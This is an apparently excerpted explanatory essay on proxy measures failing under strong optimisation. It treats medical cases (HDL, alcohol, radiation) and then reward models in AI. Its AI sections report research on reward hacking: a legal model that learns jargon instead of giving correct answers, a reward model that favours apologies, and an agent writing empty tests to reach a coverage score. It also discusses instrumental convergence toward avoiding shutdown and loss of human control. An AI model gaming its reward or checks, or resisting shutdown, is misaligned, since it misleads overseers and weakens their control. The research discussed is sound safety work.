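A U-shape alone doesn't show whether anything goes wrong at high HDL, because independent, heavy-tailed error could also bring death rates back up towards the population average. Among the Korean men, however, the death rate was highest at very high HDL, lower at low HDL, and lowest in between. The rate at very high HDL was therefore above average, which independent error can't explain.

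Some people have very high HDL because of unusual genes. Rodriguez's review concentrates on the gene *SCARB1*, which carries the instructions for a receptor the liver uses to take cholesterol out of HDL particles. If a variant damages this receptor, the liver removes less cholesterol, so cholesterol builds up in the blood and the HDL reading rises. As with Robert Wadlow's height, a fault in the usual system produces the extreme value.

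Such variants are a good candidate for a new regime, but they are probably too rare to explain the whole pattern. Suppose the death rate is 10 per 1,000 in the population, 8 among people with very high HDL from ordinary causes, and 16 among carriers of a damaging variant. Carriers would have to make up more than a quarter of the people with very high HDL to push that group's rate above the population's. *U-Shaped Lipid-CVD Links in Older Adults* (2026) suggests other mechanisms that may contribute. Oversized particles may clear cholesterol less well, and inflammation may stop HDL from working properly.

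Even in the ordinary part of the curve, higher HDL may not be the cause of the lower death rate. *Lymphocyte activation gene-3-associated protein networks are associated with HDL-cholesterol and mortality* (2022) reports that people with common gene variants that raise HDL did not have fewer heart attacks. In trials, drugs that raised HDL substantially by blocking a protein called CETP also made little or no difference. HDL seems to be mainly a sign of good health, so raising it would probably help patients little, even at levels where higher HDL goes with fewer deaths.

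### Alcohol's contested J-curve

Researchers agree that heavy drinking shortens lives, but they disagree about light drinking. In many cohorts, light drinkers have lower mortality than people who don't drink, so mortality falls slightly and then rises as consumption increases, forming a J-shaped curve. *Alcohol and life expectancy* (2025) attributes the fall to less cardiovascular disease among light and moderate drinkers. If this is right, a low dose of alcohol has the opposite effect on mortality from a high dose.

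Many people who don't drink used to, and some stopped because they were ill. *Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data* (2026) cites a finding that more than 70 percent of reviews of alcohol and mortality could have this "sick-quitter" bias, because they counted former drinkers as non-drinkers.

Suppose alcohol has no effect at all. There are 1,000 lifelong abstainers and 1,000 light drinkers. In each group, 100 people are ill and die at a rate of 28 per 1,000 a year, while the other 900 die at a rate of 8 per 1,000. Both groups therefore have an average rate of 10 per 1,000. Then 50 of the ill drinkers give up alcohol.

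| How researchers count the 50 former drinkers | Rate among drinkers | Rate in comparison group | Apparent benefit of drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As non-drinkers | 9.1 | 10.9 | 17% |
| Not at all | 9.1 | 10.0 | 9% |
| As drinkers | 10.0 | 10.0 | None |

Excluding former drinkers removes only part of the bias, because the group of current drinkers has still lost some of its sickest members. *An Opinion Paper on the Cultural Heritage of Wine Consumption* (2026), which is sympathetic to wine, raises this objection to studies that exclude former drinkers. But in this example the remaining bias makes drinking look better than it is, so the objection weakens the case that drinking is beneficial.

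Light drinkers also tend to be richer, better educated and healthier than abstainers to begin with, according to *Alcohol consumption* (2026). *Cardiac Responses to Alcohol* (2026) reports that a 2023 meta-analysis of 107 studies, which tried to remove such biases, found no reduction in mortality from low-volume drinking. It found higher mortality above 25 grams of alcohol a day, a little under two American standard drinks.

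Genetic studies avoid some of these problems. In Mendelian randomisation, researchers compare people who inherited different variants of genes that influence how much they drink. People don't choose their genes, so becoming ill or rich doesn't change which group they are in. *Alcohol consumption* reports that such studies find a steady rise in dementia risk with intake, and no protection from light drinking.

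*The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages* (2026) describes a study that followed more than half a million Chinese adults for an average of 12 years, using ordinary and genetic comparisons. Among men, drinking was associated with higher risks of 61 of the 207 diseases studied, and the researchers found no benefit at any level of drinking. They relied on self-reported drinking and didn't separate wine from spirits.

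The genetic evidence has limits too. A variant that changes drinking may also affect health in other ways, and a method that estimates one average slope can't detect a small dip in risk at low levels of drinking. Methods that can look for a dip need more assumptions. Nobody has run a long, large trial that assigned people to drink lightly or not at all.

According to most of the 2026 reviews considered here, the apparent benefit of light drinking is largely or wholly due to other differences between light drinkers and abstainers. That seems right for overall mortality. A small benefit for some heart conditions remains possible, but the J-curve is poor evidence for it, because comparing the wrong groups can produce the same curve even if alcohol has no effect.

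### Radiation at the bottom of the range

Researchers know most about the effects of radiation at high doses and have to extrapolate to the low doses that most people receive. Wakeford (2018), in *The growing importance of radiation worker studies*, explains that dose limits rest mainly on studies of survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Much of that evidence comes from those who received moderate or high doses in a very short time. The risk of cancer is well established above 100 milligrays (a measure of the energy that radiation deposits in the body), but its pattern below that is less certain, according to *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* (2022).

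The *linear no-threshold model* assumes that the additional risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero:

additional relative risk = β·dose.

Under the linear no-threshold model, removing 10 milligrays always prevents the same amount of risk. Competing models show different ways the relationship could change. In a threshold model, reducing the dose below a certain level has no further benefit (saturation). In a hormesis model, very low doses protect against cancer, so reducing them further does harm (reversal). In other models, low doses still add risk, but the risk rises more steeply or less steeply than in the linear model.

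The largest body of evidence on low doses comes from INWORKS, a study of French, British and American nuclear workers. *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis* reports that, among 308,297 workers, the rate of death from solid cancers rose by 47 percent per gray (1,000 milligrays), with a 90 percent confidence interval from 18 to 79 percent. In 2023, Richardson and colleagues updated the estimate to 52 percent.

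Smoking could distort these results if workers with higher doses also smoked more. But smoking raises the risk of lung cancer far more than the risk of most other cancers, and the estimate for lung cancer, 56 percent per gray, was only slightly higher than the estimate for all solid cancers. Smoking is therefore unlikely to account for most of the increase.

The workers' risks are similar to those of the bomb survivors, even though the workers received their doses slowly over many years. *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* (2017) reports the same for workers with total doses below 100 milligrays, though with wide confidence intervals. This is evidence against a threshold near 100 milligrays, but it can't exclude one at 5 or 10.

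No feasible study could exclude a threshold as low as 10 milligrays, roughly the dose from a CT scan. If the rate of cancer death rises by 47 percent per gray, 10 milligrays would raise it by 0.47 percent. If a quarter of people would otherwise die of solid cancer, the share would rise to about 25.1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 2.1 million people with the dose and as many without it, and would have to follow them all until they died. For a dose of 100 milligrays, it would need about 21,000 people in each group.

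Critics of the linear model emphasize this gap. *Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities* (2024) argues that very few publications report harm from low doses, and that signs of DNA damage after a low dose don't necessarily mean the person is worse off. The point about DNA damage is reasonable, but the scarcity of reported harm is weak evidence against the model because most studies are far too small to detect the harm it predicts.

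The human evidence for a protective effect is weak. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* (2018) discusses findings that cancer is less common in places with more natural radiation, but notes that these places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, where residents had low cancer mortality. A later study divided the area's residents into two groups by the radon levels in their homes and found no difference in cancer mortality.

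Regulators generally use the linear model. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends limits of 20 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 millisievert a year for the public, not counting natural and medical sources. (For X-rays and gamma rays to the whole body, a millisievert equals a milligray.) It also recommends keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable below those limits, which makes sense only if further reductions might still help. In May 2025, the US president directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by executive order to reconsider its reliance on the model.

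The worker studies give regulators a reason to keep using a straight line, but below a few tens of milligrays the line is mostly an assumption. The relationship between dose and response could change in that range without showing up in any data researchers are likely to collect.

### How well established is each change?

| Case | Apparent change | Best evidence for it | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
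| Selenium | Harm at both low and high intake | Distinct illnesses from too little and too much | None that is plausible |
| Haemoglobin | Worse outcomes with a higher target | A randomised trial, with a second pointing the same way | The drug did the harm |
| Blood sugar | More deaths with a lower target | A randomised trial that a larger one doesn't support | The treatment did the harm |
| Very high HDL | Death rates rise again | Several large cohorts and a plausible genetic mechanism | Drinking, illness and other differences |
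| Alcohol | Light drinkers die less often than abstainers | Many cohorts | Former drinkers and other differences |
| Low-dose radiation | Harm disappears or becomes a benefit | Laboratory findings and regional comparisons | A straight line, with effects too small to detect |

Selenium is the only case where both the reversal and its cause are clear. Because the haemoglobin and blood sugar trials were randomised, the more aggressive strategy probably caused the harm, but randomisation doesn't show whether the proxy value itself did. The case for a real reversal is somewhat stronger for haemoglobin, because no trial described here reached a high level safely. For HDL, the association very probably changes at high levels in some populations, but the cause is uncertain. Alcohol's J-curve appears in far more studies than the rise in risk at high HDL, but is less convincing as a real effect because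 most of those studies share the same bias.

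## Learned reward models in AI as a test case

In the medical trials, researchers could not tell whether an extreme measurement or the treatment harmed patients. AI researchers can run a cleaner experiment, because they can use a second computer model as the target and have it score as many cases as they like.

Developers can't ask people to rate every answer an AI system writes, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict the choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which gives each answer a score and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If A scores one point higher than B, about 73 percent of people would be expected to prefer A. The score is a proxy for people's judgement, which is the target.

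There are two common ways to optimize for this proxy. In *best-of-n* selection, the system writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the system itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n can only return answers the original system would sometimes write, although a larger n makes it more likely to find rare scoring mistakes. Reinforcement learning can make an answer common even if the original system would almost never have written it.

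### The gold model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, reports the founding experiment. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized for each proxy's score while also tracking the gold model's score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

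One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. According to a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Gold scores are this erratic on single questions, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

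To measure how hard they were pushing, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. They wrote d for its square root and found that these formulas fit the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the gold score gained per unit of d at the start, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. The slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (α/2β is the location of the peak, although one of the paper's captions gives it as the height.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the curve to hold near the start.

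The table shows a best-of-n curve with the illustrative values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Its proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of d, an assumption that roughly matches the observed pattern.

| Answers (n) | d, and proxy score | Gold score if β were 0 | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.94 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
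| 24 million | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula, but a formula can predict well without explaining why the curve bends.

### Matching the coefficients to Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart, and they attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. In the table, the gold score at n = 150 is 1.2 below the proxy score. On their reading, 0.4 of that gap is regressional and 0.8 is extremal. By n = 60,000, the regressional part has grown to 0.6 and the extremal part to 2.0.

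"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" starts from the linear model with normal errors, in which the gold score always rises with the proxy. The gold score fell, so that model can't fully explain the result. The paper suggests that the proxy was scoring answers unlike those in its training data, where what it had learned no longer holds. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits this explanation because they may learn rules that hold more widely.

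This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that errors with a different distribution could also explain the fall, and such errors would affect β too. The cause is also hard to infer from the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits results from methods that train no separate reward model, and that the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fits them about as well.

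### What a falling gold score rules out

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument beyond normal errors to all independent errors whose density is *log-concave*, which means that the logarithm of the density never bends upward. Normal and exponential errors are both examples. With such errors, drawing more answers never lowers the average quality of the one selected, however true quality is distributed. So if average quality falls as best-of-n draws more answers, either the error depends on quality or its density is not log-concave. Heavy-tailed errors are not log-concave, and neither are some light-tailed errors, such as the clerk's.

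The ideal solution in reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λU), where U is the proxy score and λ grows as the developer optimizes harder for that score. If U is the sum of the target V and an error X, this factor equals e^(λV)·e^(λX). When X is independent of V, e^(λX) doesn't affect the distribution of V, and e^(λV) shifts it towards higher values. The average of V therefore can't fall as λ increases, however large the errors are, provided that the scores are finite.

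In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The fall under reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the errors depended on quality, because real training only approximates the ideal solution. But it makes independent error a less likely explanation than the best-of-n results alone would suggest.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested the heavy-tail explanation on two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and also used the larger one to score 16,000 answers from a chat system. The scores of the chat answers were close to normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous but consistent with a light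 tail.

Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token strings that the larger model would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, and the chat system was extremely unlikely to write it. A system that used this string 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Best-of-n reaches that divergence only when it picks from more than a million answers. If the distribution of scores had a heavy enough tail, a system could have raised its average score a great deal with almost no divergence, by giving a tiny probability to answers with enormous scores.

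The danger from heavy tails also depends on how developers optimize against the reward model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n sampling avoids the most severe form of this failure for a broad class of reward distributions, because the highest of n scores grows only as a power of log n.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed, and that the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores came from dependence between error and quality. Answers with very high errors may have features that make them worse. Their conclusion is probably right, but the evidence is indirect, because they measured the tails of the scores and inferred those of the errors. They also didn't study OpenAI's reward models, which they say might have heavier tails.

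When tails are light, independent errors like the clerk's are another possible explanation for a fall. Even if none of the 16,000 chat answers had a garbled score, a garbling rate of one in 6,000 would remain possible.

The tails may also differ between questions. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates them separately for each question, but it uses "heavy tail" to describe scores that crowd near a fixed maximum, which is not the usual meaning of the term.

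### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how light-tailed errors that depend on quality can produce the whole rise and fall. For questions with right and wrong answers, they treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

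Suppose half of a system's answers are right. The right answers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers' scores average 0, but their standard deviation is 1.3.

| Score | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 6 | 17% |

Right answers score higher on average, so a moderately high score suggests that an answer is right. But wrong answers' scores vary more, so most of the extreme scores belong to wrong answers. With best-of-n, we calculate that accuracy rises from 50 percent for a single answer to about 71 percent for 10 to 20 answers, then falls back to 50 percent at about 3,500 answers.

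Yano and colleagues give a formula for roughly when the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores for right (c) and wrong (w) answers. The formula is only a first approximation, so in this example it gives an n* of about 260, well below the actual crossover at about 3,500. But it does show that the outcome is sensitive to the difference in spread. If the standard deviation of wrong answers were 1.2 instead of 1.3, n* would be about 270,000.

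The combined scores look much like a single bell curve, so this example fits Kwa and colleagues' measurements. It also works without unfamiliar kinds of answers, which the explanation based on training data requires. One scoring rule applies throughout, but the size of its errors depends on whether the answer is right. This breaks the independence assumption, so the mechanism isn't constant in the strict sense.

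### The possible shapes of the curve

The gold score can follow paths other than a rise and then a fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four patterns for true quality as selection gets stronger. It may keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve, a pattern they call "reward grokking".

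In Yano and colleagues' model, two separate facts determine the curve's shape. The curve starts upward if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Where it ends depends on whether right or wrong answers get the most extreme scores. Ordinary tests of reward models measure how often the better of two answers gets the higher score, so they cover only the first fact.

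Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, whatever the relationship between proxy and quality. This is too strong, because quality can turn twice. Suppose every answer below the median score is wrong and every answer above it is right, except for those between the 99th and 99.999th percentiles. Best-of-n then selects a right answer 49 percent of the time with one answer, 90 percent with 10, about 1 percent with 1,000, and almost always with a million.

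Gui and colleagues prove a weaker rule that allows this case. The best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the average-target curve, so any fall in best-of-n quality means that the average-target curve turns down somewhere. If the average-target curve has one peak, as Gao and colleagues' results suggest, Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion holds.

The difference matters because Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to choose n. Their method finds the point where true quality stops improving and treats it as the best n. They tested it with small proxy reward models (44 million parameters) on 800 questions, with 12,600 answers to each. When true quality rose and then fell, the method found a good stopping point. If quality recovers after falling, the same rule could stop too early.

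### Where best-of-n turns down in recent models

Gui and colleagues also looked for downturns in real reward models, using questions whose answers a program can check. In one set of tests, a system with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each mathematics problem, and four reward models chose among them. When the reward models received both the problem and the answer, none of the curves had a statistically clear downturn.

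When one model saw the answers without the questions, its accuracy on the harder problems peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The clear fall disappeared when Gui and colleagues put a placeholder in place of each question. Missing information therefore can't be the whole cause. The unfamiliar format probably mattered, which would make this a small example of a changed relationship.

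They also tested 65 combinations of task and reward model using public data. Downturns were rare and occurred only in code generation, which suggests that many current reward models are safe for mild selection. But the public data had only 32 answers per question, and best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores, so a defect in the top thousandth would hardly show.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold model experiment with much stronger optimization, using up to 8,192 answers per question. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so more data of the same kind raises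 the peak slowly.

### Falling quality under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning still produces clear declines in the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes systems trained on scores from rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. In the medical experiment, the gold score on a separate set of questions peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240. By step 600 it had fallen below that level, while the proxy had risen to 72 percent. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The gold questions differed from the training questions, so some of the decline could come from the system specialising in its training material.

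In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning system's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent early in training, between steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward rose. The system may have changed more than it appears from the KL divergence in the training log, which stayed below 0.01. Such logs often give an average per token, and the total over a long answer would be much larger.

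After training, accuracy on a larger test of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before. The answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon. As in the ideal case above, error that was independent of quality could remove the benefit of training but couldn't make the system worse than it was at the start. The loss of accuracy therefore suggests that error and quality were related, and that the system learned to sound like a lawyer at the expense of giving correct answers.

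Another reward model, described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. An apology may be a reasonable sign of a good answer in the training data, where it often follows a real mistake, but a system can raise its score by apologising in every answer. That would be a causal failure even before the apologies became excessive, because adding them doesn't make the answers more helpful.

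Standard tests may not reveal which reward models have such defects. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before they judge with ones that give only a verdict. The reasoning models did better on fixed test sets but usually did worse as training signals, according to a gold model. In some cases, a partly trained reward model worked better than the finished one. Fixed test sets consist mostly of ordinary answers, while training depends on how the reward model scores the unusual answers the system learns to write.

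## What each explanation implies about pushing hard on a proxy

Someone deciding how far to push a proxy usually has data only from its ordinary range, and several curves may fit those data equally well. Suppose that up to a proxy value of 3, the average target rises by 0.8 units for each unit of proxy. Above 3, it could keep rising at that rate, level off, or fall at the same rate. Suppose also that obtaining each unit of proxy uses up 0.2 units of target. The table gives the average target minus the amount used up.

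| Proxy | Constant relationship | Saturation | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

If the relationship is constant, the best choice is the highest proxy value available. Under saturation, the best choice here is 3, the point where another unit of proxy would lose more than it gains. Under reversal it is also 3, but going too far is much worse because each unit beyond 3 loses 1.0 rather than 0.2.

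A person who thinks the line either continues or reverses should push the proxy beyond 3 only if they are more than 62.5 percent sure that it continues. If a reversal would lower the target by 8 units for each extra unit of proxy, instead of 0.8, they would need to be about 93 percent sure. So the decision depends on both how likely the unfamiliar region is to be bad and how bad it might be.

### Discounting a high score

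If the relationship is constant, the option with the highest score is still the best choice among those scored, but its expected target value is lower than its score. With a correlation of 0.8, an option that scores 4 has an expected target value of 3.2, so an alternative known to be worth 3.5 is better. Garrabrant suggests using one measurement to choose an option and a second, with independent errors, to estimate its value.

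The advice to choose the highest score also assumes that all the scores are equally reliable. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and a careful assessment adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, true value makes up four fifths of a careful score. If a rough assessment adds an error with a standard deviation of 2, true value makes up only one fifth of a rough score. A rough score of 5 implies an expected value of 1.0, and a careful score of 2 implies 1.6. The option with the lower score is the better choice, even though neither relationship changes at high values.

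### Staying near familiar cases

The simplest precaution against a reversal is to raise the proxy gradually and stop when the target starts to fall. Neth calls this "chill optimization". It only requires knowing whether things are getting better or worse, not measuring the target exactly. But he points out that the effects may be delayed and that something else may have caused the decline. The method also can't help if the first step past the peak does permanent damage.

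A limit on the proxy value is less useful when the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes. An AI agent could reach 90 percent test coverage, a score that a careful programmer might also reach, by writing tests that check nothing. To prevent this, a developer has to keep the agent's behaviour, and not just its score, close to what is familiar.

*Quantilisation* is a way of doing this. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

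Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans. One of them would cause a disastrous loss of 1,000 units, and it happens to have the highest score.

| Method | Chance of choosing the disastrous plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the person | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Choose at random from the top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Choose at random from the top 1% | 1 in 100 | 10 |
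| Choose the highest score | Certain | 1,000 |

Choosing from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of imitating the person, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how harmful they are. This limit is useful as long as people rarely take the harmful actions.

### What quantilisation gives up

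If the relationship was constant after all, this caution sacrifices a large gain. The scout's ratings show how large. The table gives the average skill of the player chosen from a million, first if every rating has only the ordinary error and then if the clerk garbles one rating in a hundred.

| Choice | No garbled ratings | One in a hundred garbled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Random from the top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
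| Random from the top 2% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the clerk makes no mistakes, a scout who chooses at random from the top 2 percent gives up half the skill he could have had. If the clerk does make mistakes, the scout gets more than three times as much skill this way as he would by taking the highest rating. But choosing from the top 0.1 percent doesn't protect him, because practically every rating at that level is garbled. The fraction he chooses from has to be larger than the share of ratings that are garbled, and he may not know that share.

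Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilisation gives the best guarantee. He treats true performance as the score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over the actions people demonstrate. The best strategy depends on how the score can be wrong:

- If actions can be much worse than they score but not much better, quantilisation gives the best guarantee among strategies that depart from the demonstrations to the same degree.
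- If there is a limit to how much worse they can be, either choosing the highest score or imitating people gives the best guarantee.
- If they can be better or worse by any amount, only imitation has a guarantee. Large hidden benefits among the actions that quantilisation discards could balance large hidden losses among those it keeps.

Even in the first case, the guarantee is often weak. If hidden benefits are impossible, a quantiliser that chooses from the top fraction q can have an average hidden loss of up to k/q, compared with k for imitation. Choosing from the top 1 percent can therefore add up to 99k to the average hidden loss. If scores are normally distributed, it also raises the average score by about 2.7 standard deviations, so it improves on imitation's guarantee only if k is below about 0.027 standard deviations.

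Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, while its true performance depended on how far it travelled and how long it stayed up. A program trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers beat the score-maximising programs in all three tasks. They also clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which quantilisation had a theoretical guarantee. The quantilisers learned from limited recordings of people playing, so they only approximated the method the theory describes.

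MIRI notes that quantilisation depends strongly on the base distribution and works poorly in repeated games. A 1 percent chance of disaster may be acceptable once, but over 100 independent choices it becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster.

### From imperfect proxies to catastrophe

These precautions matter most if pushing too hard could be disastrous. A common argument that it would be has this form:

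1. Every proxy is imperfect.
2. Strong optimisation selects for the imperfection.
3. Therefore, strong optimisation of any proxy ends in disaster.

The first premise is hard to dispute for complicated goals. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defends it for general-purpose AI. People can't state everything they want as a mathematical objective, and training on finite data with finite computing power doesn't produce a system that perfectly satisfies even the stated objective.

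The second premise is also true in a weak sense, but selecting for a high score selects for a high target value as well as a large error. In the linear model, stronger optimisation improves the result even though the score overstates it by more.

The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. A constant linear relationship produces a shortfall, and even heavy-tailed errors can't make selection worse than choosing at random if they are independent of the target. The argument needs a further premise: *the options with the highest proxy values have disastrously low target values, and the optimiser is capable of reaching them.*

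Maier and colleagues add the premise that the gap between proxy and goal probably has a heavier tail than the goal itself, and conclude that strong optimisation would plausibly make things worse by default. But heavy tails aren't enough to make things worse. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of unlimited harm, the gap also had to have a heavier tail where the goal was worse. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can measure the relevant tails in advance, but this doesn't make the dangerous case likely.

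Their better reason is that the gap can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves unconstrained. To argue that this leads to a loss of human control, they also rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. They want to limit how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand.

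### Things the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which first appeared in 2020, give the strongest case that omissions lead to harm. In their model, the world has several attributes that people care about, and the proxy covers only some of them. The main assumptions are:

- More of any attribute is better for people, if nothing else changes.
- More of any attribute uses up more of a limited resource.
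- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy always rises with the attributes it covers.
- The optimiser keeps going until it reaches the highest proxy value that the resources allow, or gets as close to it as it can.

If the optimiser settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one of those attributes slightly, freeing some of the resource without affecting the proxy, and use that resource to raise an attribute the proxy covers. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

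Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, with starting values chosen for illustration.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy | Total value |
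|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Unlike regressional error, this is a reversal that leaves people worse off than when they started, though they lose only about a fifth of the original value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal".

A second theorem, on unlimited harm, requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible to reach or very bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns can meet the first requirement. Suppose the value of the world is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), resources allow x and y to add up to 10, and the proxy is x alone. With 5 of each, the value is about −0.01. The harm from maximising x depends on how far y can fall. The value drops to −1 if y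 can fall only to 0, to about −148 if y can fall to −5, and to about −22,000 if y can fall to −10.

One objection to the model is that improving one attribute never reduces the resources needed to improve another, although several can improve together while there are resources to spare. In reality, a site that makes its users miserable may lose them, and its advertising revenue with them. An optimiser would then have a reason to protect wellbeing even though the proxy leaves it out. This weakens the result, but the worry remains because the optimiser would protect wellbeing only as far as doing so helped revenue.

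### Neth's criticism

Sven Neth's paper (2026 version, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) argues that the second theorem's condition is too weak, because it doesn't ensure any harm unless some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The paper also argues that the condition is too strong, because it requires a target with no lower limit, and proxies can clearly fail without one.

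He suggests separating two kinds of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best possible outcome minus the value of the outcome reached by maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting value minus the value of that same outcome. In the content example, these are 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 and 18 − 14.1 = 3.9. Under a constant relationship, ideal proxy loss is usually positive and actual proxy loss is usually negative, because people miss the best outcome but still end up better off than when they started.

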